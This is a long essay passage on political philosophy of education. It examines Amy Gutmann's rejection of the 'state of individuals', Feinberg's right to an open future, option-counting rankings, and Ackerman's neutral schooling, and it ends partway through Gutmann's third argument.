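# The "State of Individuals" and the Impossibility of Value-Neutral Schooling

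## Gutmann's question and the "state of individuals"

Value-neutral schooling is the idea that schools can educate children without steering them towards any particular view of how to live. Much of the modern argument about it starts from *Democratic Education* (1987), by the American political philosopher Amy Gutmann. Gutmann called one version of the idea the "state of individuals", in which schools would offer every child the widest possible choice among ways of life and favour none of them. She rejected it. Other critics reject it too, often on the simpler ground that every school shapes its pupils' characters and preferences, whatever its staff intend, so a neutral school could not exist.

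Gutmann asks who should have the authority to shape the education of future citizens. This is different from asking which education is best, because a parent or a philosopher may have a firm and even correct view of the best education and still face neighbours who disagree. Gutmann draws this distinction in a passage highlighted in Hauptli's (2026) philosophy course notes, *Gutmann On How Our Democratic Society Should Make Decisions About Education*. Citizens act on their moral ideals when they raise children or vote for a school board, but they cannot simply turn those ideals into public policy, "however objective they are", unless all their fellow citizens agree.

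Gutmann holds that any answer to her question is political. In a later essay, *Democracy & Democratic Education* (1993), she points out that to educate is to govern, with the old governing the young and people who know things governing people who don't. Pupils have no say in the matter, and adults who lose the argument over the curriculum will still live alongside the people it educates. Immanuel Kant had suggested leaving schools to the judgment of the most enlightened experts, but that is also a political choice about who rules. Gutmann replies that public debate about schools teaches citizens something about education and about each other, which they would lose if experts ran everything.

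Gutmann uses a dispute over sex education in Fairfax County, Virginia, to argue that schools can't stay neutral by teaching only the basics, meaning reading, writing, arithmetic and nothing that parents quarrel over. In a dispute like this, some residents want the schools to teach the subject and others think it belongs at home. If the school board drops it and sticks to the basics, the second group gets exactly what it asked for. The board has also acted on a moral judgment that what children learn about sex is a private matter for families, just as it would have acted on the opposite judgment by offering the course.

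Compromises don't obviously help. In *Moral Pluralism and Sex Education*, Corngold (2013) considers and cautions against four policies: leave the subject out, limit it to biology, reproduction and disease prevention, add a "value-neutral" survey of rival views about sexual morality, or teach a detailed code of sexual conduct. The facts-only course comes closest to a compromise, but a teacher who explains only how contraception works presents it as a technical matter, and a parent who thinks contraception is sinful will say that whether it is merely technical is the point in dispute.

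Teaching even the three Rs involves some moral education. Hauptli (2023), in *Supplement For Third Class*, quotes Gutmann's observation that ordinary schools insist that pupils sit in their seats next to children of other races and religions, raise their hands before speaking, hand in homework on time and be good sports on the playing field. Schools don't timetable this as moral instruction, and most parents would be annoyed if they stopped insisting on it.

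In *Republican Citizenship in a Democratic Society*, a review of Gutmann's book, the legal scholar Suzanna Sherry (1988) reports that Gutmann would let a democratic majority decide whether schools teach sex education. Gutmann's point about Fairfax County is narrower: a school board cannot avoid the moral question, however modest the curriculum it chooses, so it still matters who gets to answer it.

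### The three traditional answers and Gutmann's own

Gutmann sorts the traditional answers into three. In the family state, which she takes from Plato, the state holds all authority over education, and rulers who know the one good life teach every child to want it. In the state of families, parents hold that authority, either because they best protect their children's interests or because they have a natural right to it. She attributes this view to John Locke, Thomas Aquinas and the American legal philosopher Charles Fried. Her objection to the family state is that rulers may not impose even a true account of the good life on people who are not persuaded by it. Her objections to the state of families are that some parents, such as racist ones, will not equip their children to reason about politics, and that children belong to a political community as well as to a family. The state of individuals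 responds to both views by letting neither rulers nor parents fix a child's way of life. Gutmann gives its supporters' two goals as "opportunity for choice and neutrality among conceptions of the good life" (p. 34). She names John Stuart Mill, the Victorian philosopher who wanted public examinations to cover only matters of fact, as its classic source, and the legal theorist Bruce Ackerman as its leading modern one.

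A conception of the good is a person's view of what makes a life worth living. It may be religious, such as the belief that the point of life is to serve God, or secular, such as a devotion to art, family or public service. Political neutrality means that the state does not take sides among such views. *Liberal neutrality on the good* describes this doctrine as a generalization of religious tolerance, since its supporters think the state should not back one view of the worthwhile life, just as it should not back one church. A neutral school would likewise not favor any of these views in educating its pupils.

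Autonomy is the capacity to examine one's ends and live by one's own judgment of them. The two goals don't include the word, but autonomy is the reason anyone would want them. Having many possible lives to choose from is little use to a person who cannot compare them, so Gutmann has the supporters of this view ask that children be able to choose "freely and rationally". Autonomy in this sense does not require people to reject their upbringing, so a woman who keeps her childhood faith after thinking hard about it is as autonomous as her brother who leaves it after doing the same.

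The ideal is more modest than its critics sometimes suppose. Sherry quotes a second formula from the same page of Gutmann's book, on which the best policy "maximizes future choice without prejudicing children towards any controversial conception of the good life". Gutmann also says that educators in a state of individuals must not bias children's choices among *good* lives. So a teacher there could tell a class that swindling pensioners is a bad way to live, since hardly anyone disputes it, but not that a life of prayer is better than a life in business. These two qualifications protect the ideal from some easy refutations, but someone must still decide which lives are good and which conceptions are controversial, and people disagree about that too.

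That somebody is probably a teacher. Sherry, who in 1988 thought the theory was perhaps the most commonly held theory of education, observes that it gives control to professional educators in order to keep out the values of parents and the state. Its appeal is still easy to see. Ackerman wants schools to give children "a sense of the very different lives that could be theirs", and the philosopher Joel Feinberg's claim that a child has a right to an "open future" appeals to many people for a similar reason.

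Gutmann's alternative, which she calls a democratic state of education, divides authority among citizens, parents and professional educators. In the American version, Congress would set minimum standards, states and localities would carry them out and add to them, and teachers would stop majorities from merely reproducing their own beliefs. Two principles limit all three groups. Under nonrepression, they may not use education to restrict rational consideration of different ways of life, and under nondiscrimination, they may not exclude any educable child from an education adequate for taking part in democratic politics. Within those limits, a majority may choose textbooks and accept or reject sex education, but it may not require the teaching of creationism or ban library books arbitrarily.

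Gutmann says outright that nonrepression is not neutral among conceptions of the good life. She also says that schools should teach veracity, nonviolence, toleration and mutual respect because people cannot deliberate together without them. She accepts that such virtues will bias citizens towards some ways of life and away from others.

### Impossible, undesirable or unauthorized

"Schools can't be neutral", "schools shouldn't be neutral" and "nobody has the right to make schools neutral" are separate claims, though it is easy to move from the first to the second and then to the third without noticing. Gutmann's writings contain some support for each.

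The Fairfax County dispute and the list of classroom rules both support the claim that schools cannot be value-neutral, but how strongly they support it depends on what neutrality requires. If a neutral school must have no effect on which lives its pupils find attractive, one seating plan may be enough to rule out neutrality. If the school only has to avoid arguing for one way of life over another, the seating plan proves very little. A weaker version of the claim is that a school might be neutral or might widen its pupils' choices, but cannot do both. Gutmann's example is Amish children, who she suggests may end up with a greater range of choice if the school biases their education towards the values that the surrounding society favours. In that case, a school that wanted to widen their choices would have to give up some neutrality.

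A critic can argue that neutral schooling is undesirable while granting, for the sake of argument, that it is possible. Gutmann asks why freedom should be the only end of education when most people also value things that conflict with it, such as the moral sensibility to tell good lives from bad ones and a character inclined to choose the good ones. She says that a well-formed character constrains a person's choices at least as much as it expands them. Honest people have fewer careers open to them than dishonest people, and few parents regret this for their children.

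Gutmann's argument depends little on the impossibility of value-neutral schooling, as her treatment of values clarification shows. Supporters of liberal neutrality favoured this teaching method, which was widespread in American schools when she wrote. Hauptli quotes Gutmann granting that the method carries values of its own and objecting only that it is "laden with the wrong values". Pupils learn to treat every moral opinion as equally worthy, including the opinion that some of their classmates are inferior. If every method carries values, then carrying them is no objection to any particular method, and a critic has to say what is wrong with the values it carries.

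The remaining claim is about authority. A philosopher might produce a sound proof that neutral schooling is both possible and best for children, but Gutmann says on page 37 that being right is neither necessary nor sufficient here, because parents and citizens have a legitimate interest in passing on some of their most important values whether or not they are right. She uses the same argument against Plato's philosopher-kings. In her 1993 essay, she repeats the charge in political terms, arguing that the philosophers of the state of individuals have not justified imposing neutrality on citizens who reasonably value civic virtue as well as individual freedom.

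The three claims could all come up at one school board meeting. A panel of experts has proposed a sex education course that describes every view of sexual morality and recommends none. One resident says the course will still push pupils toward some views, because the panel had to choose which ones to include and how long to spend on each. Another says the course may well be neutral but shouldn't be, because teenagers ought to learn that coercion is wicked, not merely that some people think so. A third likes the course but objects that nobody elected the panel. The board could answer any one of these objections without addressing the other two.

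The claim that neutrality is impossible is the most popular of the three, but it proves less than it seems to. No judge is perfectly impartial, yet people still want judges to be as impartial as they can. A defender of the state of individuals can likewise concede that no teacher is perfectly neutral, but argue that some schools come closer than others and that coming closer is better. To answer this, a critic has to show either that "closer" has no clear meaning or that getting closer would sacrifice something more valuable. The authority claim, by contrast, is stronger if neutrality is impossible, because whatever the experts impose in the name of neutrality will then be one particular outlook, and citizens who object to it can fairly ask why that one was chosen.

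The impossibility of neutral schooling also doesn't settle who should be in charge. Gutmann and the philosopher Kyla Ebels-Duggan agree that schools will convey some outlook, but they disagree about whose it should be. In *Moral Education in the Liberal State*, Ebels-Duggan doubts that a school could present many worldviews neutrally. She concludes that no single educational approach should have a monopoly of state-sponsored schools, and that reasonable citizens should have latitude to choose the worldview in which their own children are educated. Gutmann objects to voucher schemes, in which parents spend public money at schools of their choice, because they leave too little room for democratic deliberation.

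The authority argument is also the one most likely to be turned against Gutmann. Nonrepression binds parents and majorities who would prefer that children not weigh up rival ways of life. They could object, as she does to neutrality, that others are imposing it on citizens who reasonably value something else. Her defence is that the principle comes from democracy itself, since a society that stifles deliberation in its children cannot go on governing itself, and that citizens are already committed to "collectively re-creating the society that we share". Hauptli asks whether that "we" includes everyone or only a majority. Gutmann partly anticipates the question, writing that her theory commands allegiance to the extent that Americans share this commitment or insist on living in a way that requires others to share it. That covers most people who disagree with her, because most of them vote,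 want public schools and expect their neighbours to tolerate them. It is much less clear that it covers a community like the Amish, who ask mainly to be left alone.

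## Can a school maximize a child's future options?

Supporters of the state of individuals want schools to maximize children's future choice, which assumes that someone could tell which of two upbringings had left a child with more choice. The best-known argument for keeping a child's choices open is in "The Child's Right to an Open Future", a 1980 essay by the American philosopher of law Joel Feinberg. Feinberg was responding to what Ebels-Duggan, in *Featured Philosop-her*, calls the liberal dilemma of childrearing. Raising children seems to consist largely of shaping their values, yet liberals are usually suspicious of anyone who imposes a view of the good life on others.

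Feinberg says that children share some rights with adults, such as the right not to be assaulted. Other adult rights, such as the right to practise the religion of one's choice, make sense only for a person who can choose. A two-month-old can't choose a religion, but adults can act now in ways that will leave her no choice later. Feinberg therefore says that she has "rights-in-trust", which adults must save for her until she grows up. He gives the example of the right to walk down a public pavement. An infant can't walk yet, but someone who cut off her legs would violate that right before she could use it.

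Feinberg calls the whole collection of rights-in-trust the right to an open future, and he thinks a narrow schooling can violate it. He writes that an education which fits a child for only one way of life "forecloses irrevocably his other options" (quoted in Bandman, 2001, *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*). A boy educated this way may become a pious Amish farmer, but he will find it hard to become an engineer or a doctor.

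Millum points out in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014) that Feinberg gives two answers to how much has to stay open. In one place, Feinberg says that a violation closes "certain key options", which suggests a fairly short list. In another, he says that education should send children into the adult world "with as many open opportunities as possible", which is close to the formula that Gutmann attributes to the state of individuals. Bandman complains that Feinberg doesn't stick to this larger demand. Feinberg accepted the result in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, the 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court let Amish parents end their children's schooling after the eighth grade. His reason was that two more years mattered little to the child and perhaps a great deal to the sect. But if education must give children as many opportunities as possible, those two years can't be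 dismissed.

Feinberg also saw a difficulty in the idea that people determine their own lives. To do so, an adult must already have a self, including values, tastes and habits. If she made that self, she must have had an earlier self to make it with, and so on back to infancy. Self-fulfilment raises a similar problem. Parents can't simply ask which upbringing will satisfy their daughter's interests, because her upbringing partly determines what those interests will be.

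His answer is that a self grows gradually. Heredity and early surroundings give a child some inclinations from the start, and at each stage she contributes a little more to the person she is becoming. Murdoch (2014) sets out this account in *Re-defining an Open Future* and finds it plausible as far as it goes. This account deals with the regress, but parents and teachers still contribute most when the child contributes least. A school can't wait for the child's own self to choose, because the school helps form that self.

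### From adult rights to children's options

Millum distinguishes three readings of the right to an open future. On the weak reading, adults need only let children develop the capacity to choose. On the moderate reading, children should also reach adulthood with a reasonable range of skills and options. On the strong reading, adults must keep open, as far as feasible, everything a grown person would be free to do. Hardly anyone disputes the weak reading, so it settles few arguments about schools. Most philosophers who cite Feinberg mean the moderate one.

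Feinberg's method, however, leads to the strong reading. The method is to take an adult right, list the actions it protects, and work out which capacities, skills and options a person needs for each of them. Adults must then prevent anything in childhood that could deprive the child of one of these. Millum points out that this procedure has no step for removing items from the list. The right to choose an occupation protects the bassoonist as fully as the nurse, so anyone who wants to drop the bassoon lessons needs a reason beyond the right itself for thinking that nursing matters more.

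Millum then argues that the derivation fails anyway, and that the example of the legs makes it look stronger than it is. Cutting off an infant's legs violates the infant's existing right to keep their body whole, so it would be wrong even if the child were never going to walk. It also takes away the child's ability to walk at all, which is much worse than losing access to some particular walks. Millum compares the right to own property. A person can have that right in full while owning almost nothing, and it doesn't oblige anyone to give them a house. Children may likewise have a right to develop the ability to choose without having a right to any particular set of options.

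Feinberg also hints at a more formal argument, which Millum reconstructs. Adults have a right to make certain choices themselves, and nobody may make those choices for them without a very strong reason. Children who become autonomous adults will have the same right. Since it will be wrong to make those choices for them once they are adults, it is already wrong to do so while they are children.

The last step is the weak one, because respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. In Millum's example, a man agrees today to lend someone his pen, though he refused yesterday and would refuse again tomorrow. The borrower still has his permission. A defender of Feinberg could reply that a baby, unlike this man, has no present decision to respect, so others can respect only her later decisions. Millum grants in a note that the question is open for people who are not yet autonomous.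 But Feinberg's argument was supposed to settle that question, so it can't assume the answer. The objection leaves the right unproven, but it doesn't show that children have no such right.

The strong reading also has consequences that few people would accept. The right to political speech covers publishing a newspaper and broadcasting on television, and no parent or government could equip every eighteen-year-old to do both. Suppose instead that parents only have to avoid closing options. Millum describes a father, Graeme, who lives near a popular sect that admits only people baptized as infants. Graeme refuses the leader's offer of a free baptism at home for his baby daughter, so she can never join. Another parent, Shamina, takes an attractive job in a city where her son's new school is adequate but has no music lessons and one fewer foreign language. Both parents have made a child's future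 less open, but neither seems to have violated anyone's rights. A head teacher who drops German to pay for a school nurse is in much the same position as Shamina.

Feinberg expects parents to pass on their values by example and precept, but he says that an ideal, neutral state would expose the child to as wide and random a mixture of influences as it could, and give each the same chance to take hold. Murdoch objects that she would not want her own child to meet racist views as much as tolerant ones. Millum argues that a right to an open future could not support this neutrality anyway, because adults have no general right that other people leave their preferences alone. A doctor may put a man off whisky by explaining the evidence on cancer, though not by hypnotizing him without his consent. If adults don't have the right, it can't be held in trust for children. So even a sound version of Feinberg's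 argument would support only one of the two goals of the state of individuals, opportunity. Its supporters would need another argument for the other goal, neutrality among conceptions of the good.

Millum finds the moderate reading quite plausible, and it has a natural argument behind it. The power to choose is worth little to a person with nothing to choose from, so if adults owe children that power, they also owe them a decent range of options. But this argument begins with the value of the options. To use it, we must already know which options people are entitled to, and Feinberg's method was supposed to establish that.

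Feinberg's two underlying values, self-determination and self-fulfilment, don't give the moderate reading enough content either. Parents who left a child to work out morality alone, for the sake of her self-determination, would be neglecting her. A shy child may also be better off if adults sometimes push her against her natural inclinations. The missing content therefore has to come from some other view about what children need or which lives are worth having.

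### A timetable with too few hours

Claudia Mills, in *The Child's Right to an Open Future?* (2003), questions whether keeping a child's future open is either possible or desirable. The impossibility is easiest to see in how children spend their time. Altman (2019), in *Taking Precautions When Shaping a Child's Values*, describes parents who let a child neglect schoolwork to specialize in piano, chess or gymnastics, and ultra-Orthodox parents in Israel who think secular lessons waste time that their son could spend on religious texts. In each case, Altman says, whatever the parents choose will deprive the child of opportunities that might later be important.

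Suppose a boy has 12 hours a week to spare outside the ordinary curriculum, or about 6,000 hours over ten years. Suppose also that he would need 5,000 hours to have a chance of becoming a concert pianist, another 5,000 to become a Talmud scholar, and 2,000 each for engineering, nursing and translation. (All the figures are invented.) He can keep three futures open by preparing for engineering, nursing and translation. If he takes up the piano seriously, he has 1,000 hours left, which isn't enough for anything else on the list. Keeping all five open would take 16,000 hours, or 32 hours a week on top of school.

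A school that maximized the number of options would choose engineering, nursing and translation for this boy and for every other child with the same number of hours, however musical, so it would never train a pianist. The policy favours lives that take little time to prepare for, which is odd because it was supposed to favour no way of life. It disadvantages lives that need an early and single-minded start, including some religious lives.

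Defenders of maximizing can fairly reply that some lessons, such as reading, are useful to almost everybody and open far more options than they close. Altman also treats providing goods that will be useful in any possible future as an easy decision for parents. But a school soon faces harder decisions, probably at about the age when pupils begin to drop subjects.

### Comparing two sets of lives

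The philosopher Frank Dietrich has applied a similar thought to whole communities. He grants that the majority culture offers young adults many more options than a traditionalist religious community. But people in a community like the Amish have some options that outsiders don't. A man from the suburbs can buy a farm and a buggy at thirty, but he can't acquire an Amish childhood, including what he would have learned and the people he would have known.

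A small example shows why this matters. Suppose that an ordinary upbringing leaves a child able to become an engineer, a nurse or a carpenter, and that an Amish upbringing leaves the same child able to become an Amish farmer or a carpenter:

Ordinary upbringing = {engineer, nurse, carpenter}

Amish upbringing = {Amish farmer, carpenter}

The ordinary upbringing lets a child become a carpenter, an engineer or a nurse, while the Amish upbringing lets a child become a carpenter or an Amish farmer. If the Amish set held only the carpenter, anyone who values having more options could rank the ordinary set higher without comparing the lives themselves. But each set holds a life that the other lacks. One way to rank them is to give each life a weight and add up the weights in each set. The carpenter adds the same amount to both, so the ordinary upbringing ranks higher only if the engineer and the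 nurse together weigh more than the Amish farmer. If every life has a weight of 1, the ordinary upbringing wins by 3 to 2. An Amish bishop might give farming within the community a weight of 3 and every other life a weight of 1, and then the Amish upbringing wins by 4 to 3.

The bishop's weights reflect a view of the good life. Equal weights look more neutral, so a defender of the state of individuals could argue that schools should count the options without judging which are better.

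### Where counting leads

Economists have studied the general version of this problem. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom*, sets it up as follows. Start with a finite list of options. Any non-empty selection from the list is an opportunity set, and the task is to rank these sets by how much freedom of opportunity they provide. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that three plausible axioms leave only one way to do it. In words, the axioms are:

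- **Indifference between no-choice situations.** Any two sets with one option each provide the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- **Strict monotonicity.** A set of two different options provides more freedom than either option alone.
- **Independence.** If the same new option joins two sets that both lacked it, their ranking stays the same.

A consistent ranking that satisfies all three must go by the number of options and nothing else. ("Consistent" here means that if one set ranks at least as high as another, and that one at least as high as a third, the first also ranks at least as high as the third.)

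The two upbringings show how the proof works. By the no-choice axiom, {nurse} and {Amish farmer} provide equal freedom. By independence, they remain equal when the carpenter is added to both, so {nurse, carpenter} and {Amish farmer, carpenter} provide equal freedom. Repeated swaps of this kind, one life at a time, show that any two sets of the same size are equal. By strict monotonicity, {engineer, nurse} provides more freedom than {nurse}. By independence again, {engineer, nurse, carpenter} provides more than {nurse, carpenter}, which was equal to the Amish set. So the ordinary upbringing provides more freedom, and the proof uses no information about what any of these lives is like.

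Pattanaik and Xu call counting options a "naive principle", though it may seem to be just what a neutral school needs. It gives strange answers when some options are nearly alike. Suppose one school prepares its pupils to be tax accountants, payroll accountants or auditors, and another prepares them to be tax accountants or monks. By the count, the first school provides more freedom, although most people would say its pupils have less of a choice.

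Most of the problem comes from the independence axiom. A pupil who can only become a payroll accountant and a pupil who can only become a monk are equally free, because neither has a choice. Suppose both gain the option of becoming a tax accountant. The second pupil now has a more varied choice than the first, whose two options are similar. Under independence, the two must still count as equally free because they gained the same option, so someone who cares about variety has good reason to reject the axiom.

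Counting also depends on how finely someone describes the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* includes the objection to maximizing that a future adult may have no determinate number of options. In the example, "Amish farmer" could be counted as three lives: keeping dairy cows, growing apples and raising corn. The Amish upbringing would then offer four lives to the other's three. But someone could also divide engineering into its branches. Whoever writes the list can therefore decide which upbringing comes out ahead without any change to either one.

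The ways to repair the count bring back the judgments it was supposed to avoid. Measuring how different the options are from one another requires someone to decide whether a nun's life is closer to a nurse's or to a hermit's. Ryan mentions ranking rules that use outside information, such as the value to the person of the best option in the set. These rules may work tolerably well for adults with settled tastes, but for pupils they rely on preferences that the school has helped to form, which is the circularity that worried Feinberg.

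### Enough options instead of the most

Many defenders of an open future don't call for maximizing a child's options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether it harms a child not to learn every instrument in the orchestra, and suggests that children need *enough* autonomy to make reasonable choices about their lives. Mianna Lotz, who replied to Mills in *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future* (2006), takes a similar position. In a passage Millum quotes, she says parents should help provide "a range of feasible and valuable options", along with skills such as critical reflection.

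The word "feasible" addresses the objection that nobody can keep every option open, and "valuable" addresses another, which the encyclopedia attributes to Mills, that some options are immoral or otherwise worthless. For example, a child gains nothing when parents preserve the option of becoming a pickpocket.

Lotz's reply is sensible and probably describes what most good schools try to do, but it requires someone to judge which options are valuable. The state of individuals was meant to keep schools out of that judgment wherever it is controversial. Millum also observes that when Lotz works out what parents owe their children, she abandons Feinberg's derivation and draws on other philosophers' arguments about helping people become autonomous.

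In a later paper, *No right to an open future*, Millum (2025) goes further and denies that there is a good argument for any distinct right of this kind, whether it forbids adults to close options or requires them to provide some. Where claims made in its name are justified, he argues, the child's interests or other uncontroversial rights are enough to justify them. On this view, a school that never teaches a girl to read wrongs her because she needs to read, and appealing to her open future adds nothing. This simplifies the easy cases but leaves the hard ones, because an Amish parent and a state inspector may disagree about what a child's interests are.

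Dietrich concludes from the comparison of communities that a state can't claim to be neutral if it tries to give every child the greatest possible set of options. He argues that defenders of an open future therefore have to become perfectionists, who think the state may promote autonomous lives because they are better. He prefers neutrality, and would have the state largely stay out of how fundamentalist communities educate their own children.

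Altman tries to avoid both positions. He accepts that the state may not impose duties on parents for the sake of autonomy, but he argues that religious parents can't reasonably object in the same way to authenticity, by which he means taking part in activities that reflect one's own values. His example is a boy from an ultra-Orthodox family in Israel who later leaves the community and struggles to find work because of his poor education. The head of a group suing the Israeli government over such poor schooling estimates that about half of ultra-Orthodox boys attend schools that teach mathematics only to a third-grade level.

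Altman would have parents compare two mistakes: leaving a child without schooling he turns out to need, and giving him schooling he turns out not to need, which takes time away from religious study. They should consider how likely each mistake is and how bad it would be from the point of view of the adult their child becomes. Some sources Altman cites put the share of Amish children who stay in the community as high as 85 percent. If 15 in every 100 leave, extra secular schooling is the better choice when leaving without it is more than about 5.7 times (85 divided by 15) as bad as staying with it.

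People could at least gather evidence on that question by asking those who left and those who stayed, but they couldn't find out how many options a child has in a similar way. The 85 percent isn't fixed, though. The ultra-Orthodox parents in Altman's example exclude secular subjects partly because they expect outside ideas to tempt their son away. If they are right, the extra schooling will also change how many children leave.

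## Ackerman's neutral education and Gutmann's reply

In *Social Justice in the Liberal State* (1980), Bruce Ackerman bases his defence of neutral schooling on his answer to a more general question, how people can justify power over things that others want. His defence doesn't depend on counting anyone's options.

Ackerman imagines explorers arriving on a new world whose one resource, manna, can turn into anything a person likes. There isn't enough for everybody, so anyone who takes some can expect a challenge. Under Ackerman's three rules, the holder must respond with a reason rather than simply silence the challenger. The reason must be consistent with the reasons he gives on other occasions. It must also be neutral, so he may not claim that his conception of the good is better than a fellow citizen's or that he is intrinsically superior. This rules out "I would build a cathedral with it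 and you would build a casino" but allows "I am at least as good as you, so I should get at least as much," which Ackerman uses to argue for equal starting shares.

Under the neutrality rule, the cathedral builder can still believe that cathedrals are better than casinos, tell everyone he meets, and spend his own share on a cathedral. The rule only prevents him from using that belief to justify having power over anyone else.

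### From manna to schools

Bringing up a child is also an exercise of power. Ackerman calls newborn children "radically incomplete". They depend on adults for food, language, habits and a first idea of how people live. They can't yet take part in the conversation that is supposed to justify power, but another adult can ask for reasons on their behalf, and they can ask for themselves when they are older.

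Ruth is an invented four-year-old whose strict Baptist parents take her to chapel and keep her away from every other religion. A neighbour asks what entitles them to control her surroundings. They would break the neutrality rule if they said that theirs is the true faith. They can say instead that Ruth has to learn some language and some set of habits before she can understand an alternative to them, and that she would probably learn very little if adults gave her a different religion each day of the week. Ackerman calls what she needs cultural coherence. A Hindu or atheist family could give the same answer, so Ruth's parents can give it without ranking their way of life above another family's.

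The answer gets weaker as Ruth grows up. At fourteen she can follow an argument and compare her family with others, and nobody can seriously claim that a lesson on Buddhism would leave her without a culture. If her parents want to keep her out of that lesson, they need another reason, probably that they think Buddhism is false. Schools should therefore introduce children to more ways of life as they become able to understand them. Ackerman compares this kind of education to exploring a globe. Children start at different points, depending on their families, and their teachers help them see the rest. Ruth may keep her parents' views or adopt ones they have never held.

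In a passage that Gutmann quotes, Ackerman denies that adults may treat future citizens "as if we were master gardeners" who can tell a weed from a flower. On this view, Ruth's teacher may know far more than she does about chemistry or Buddhism, but he has no right to decide that her wish to become a missionary is a bad one.

Her parents have no such right either. Bredemeier (1982), reviewing Ackerman's book, lists parental control of children's education among the things it rules out, because such control gives parents unwarranted power over their children. Parents are in charge in the early years only because a small child needs coherence, and their authority shrinks as that need does. Ackerman opposes ordinary voucher schemes for a similar reason, since like-minded parents could together run schools that never widened their children's outlook.

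These rules disadvantage some doctrines. Suppose a sect believes that people who know the truth should rule people who don't. A teacher can describe this belief to a class, and Ruth can join the sect when she grows up. But the sect can't use its belief to justify choosing a public school's textbooks or keeping children away from other views. Both are uses of power, and the neutrality rule excludes the only reasons the sect's doctrine supplies for them. Ackerman's neutrality holds among people who accept his rules of conversation, but it doesn't extend to a doctrine that rejects them.

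### Choosing from nowhere

Gutmann gives three arguments against the state of individuals, all within a few pages of *Democratic Education*. One of them, on page 35, concerns how a person becomes able to choose at all. Written out in steps, it goes like this:

1. To choose rationally among ways of life, a person needs some sense of who she is and what matters to her.
2. Children acquire that sense when adults encourage some of their desires and discourage others.
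3. Doing this limits what the children will later be inclined to choose.
4. So adults who want children to choose rationally must first limit their choices.
5. The state of individuals forbids such limits, because it wants children to have the widest range of choice and no bias towards any of the good lives in it.
6. So the state of individuals undermines the capacity for choice that it is supposed to provide.

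Gutmann writes, in a passage that Hauptli quotes, that without a prior sense of who we are, "our choices will be endless and meaningless". For example, a boy whom nobody had ever encouraged to like or dislike anything could read about a monastery and a bank and have no basis for preferring either. Gutmann still held a version of this view decades later, writing in *Educating for Individual Freedom and Democratic Citizenship* (2021, first published in 2010) that people can creatively make their own identities but not from nothing.

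Ackerman can accept the first four steps, because they are more or less his case for cultural coherence, but he would object to the fifth. His rule allows adults to limit a small child's choices as long as they don't justify the limits by claiming that their own way of life is better, and Ruth's parents didn't need to claim that. The argument therefore defeats unlimited openness, including any scheme that exposes children to everything from the start and leaves them to sort it out, but not a neutrality that applies to the reasons adults give.

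In *Cultural Coherence and the Schooling for Identity Maintenance*, Merry (2005) reaches a similar conclusion about small children, but he argues from their well-being rather than from neutrality. He warns that limitless choices may paralyse people, and he considers a two-stage education. In the early grades, school matches the home, which may matter most for minority children whose values the wider society ignores or disparages. In adolescence, pupils meet other ways of life and examine their own beliefs more critically. Merry cites the philosopher Eamonn Callan, who suggests that a limited period of separate schooling may even prepare children for liberal citizenship better than a common school could.

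Merry admits that it isn't clear when the second stage should begin, and that children differ too much for one rule to suit them all. He also doubts that early exposure does the damage people fear, since contact with outsiders may strengthen a child's attachment to her own culture. Ruth's parents may say she needs coherence until sixteen, and her school may say eleven. Both can give neutral reasons, but the age chosen will probably matter a lot to the Baptists and hardly at all to a family whose views already resemble the school's.

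The political theorist Rita Koganzon would go much further than Ackerman in limiting what children are exposed to. Koganzon (2021), in *You're Not the Boss of Me*, argues that early liberals such as John Locke and Jean-Jacques Rousseau also wanted adults to have an open future, but thought that only "a closed childhood" could preserve it. Locke wanted small children to regard their parents as "absolute governors". He worried that children badly want approval, and that if parents don't control it, other children and the fashions of the day will. A child who hasn't first learned self-control will then become an adult who is legally free but follows the crowd.

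This argument from the history of ideas doesn't establish that strictly raised children grow up to think more independently. If Locke was right, though, Ackerman's globe has a problem, because pupils who explore it together won't be equally drawn to every part. Most of them will want to go where their friends are going. Strictness could still pass Ackerman's neutrality test, since Locke's reason for it is the child's later freedom, not the superiority of her parents' way of life. The test would therefore allow either a closed childhood or early exposure to other ways of life, depending on which turns out to make adults independent. It rules out some reasons for a school's choices but leaves much of the timetable to evidence about children.

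Gutmann could add that some starting points are bad, so adults must judge some characters to be better than others. A boy raised to despise his Black classmates, for example, may have a coherent home culture and a firm sense of who he is. Ackerman can agree without giving up his rule, because it also forbids anyone to claim power on the ground of being intrinsically superior. A teacher can therefore tell the boy that his race gives him no authority over anyone. This makes Ackerman's school less vulnerable to the objection than values clarification, which Gutmann criticised for treating every moral opinion as equally worthy.

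### Freedom and good character

Gutmann's next argument, on page 37, grants that children could become free choosers and asks whether freedom is all that schools should care about:

1. Parents and citizens reasonably want education to serve other ends besides freedom, including good character.
2. Good character narrows the range of lives a person will choose at least as much as it widens it.
3. So these ends sometimes conflict with giving children the widest and least biased choice.
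4. A school that puts choice and neutrality first must give up the other ends whenever there is a conflict.
5. Nobody has shown that freedom is always worth this price.
6. So schools should not adopt the state of individuals as their whole ideal.

According to Sherry, Gutmann adds on page 43 that people want children to identify with the good of their families and take part in the politics of their society. Gutmann's answer to the master gardeners is that parents and communities are right to want to cultivate only some of the possible lives for their children, and "to prune and weed their desires and aspirations".

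The argument has merit against someone who wants to maximize choice, because few parents regret that honesty closes off some careers. In her 1993 essay, Gutmann calls the choice between giving children liberty and giving them virtue a "morally false choice". Training a child's character constrains her later choices without settling them, so an honest child can still become a monk or an accountant.

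But Ackerman isn't trying to maximize choice. He can agree that honesty, loyalty and faith are all worth more than a few extra options, and still deny that this entitles a school board to teach them. Suppose that nearly everyone in a town is Catholic and wants the public school to bring up Catholics. The townspeople value something besides freedom, and they may be right to. Gutmann wouldn't let them do it if it meant restricting pupils' rational consideration of other ways of life. So people's valuing an end can't be enough to justify teaching it, and Gutmann needs a further test for deciding which ends schools should teach.

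Gutmann's argument does make Ackerman's position harder to accept. He can leave much of moral education to parents, churches and sports clubs, which works well enough for children who have good ones. Other children get most of their moral education at school, if they get it anywhere. A teacher who is allowed to teach only what follows from the rules of neutral conversation can offer them less than most parents would want.

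### Who may overrule a parent

The last of the three arguments, also on page 37, would apply even if Ackerman had found the best possible education:

1. Being right about education is neither necessary nor sufficient for having authority over other people's children.
2. Parents and citizens have a legitimate interest in passing on some of their most important values, whether or not those values are right.
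3. Supporters of the state of individuals would impose neutral schooling on parents and citizens who reject it.
4. They justify this by arguing that neutrality is the right ideal.
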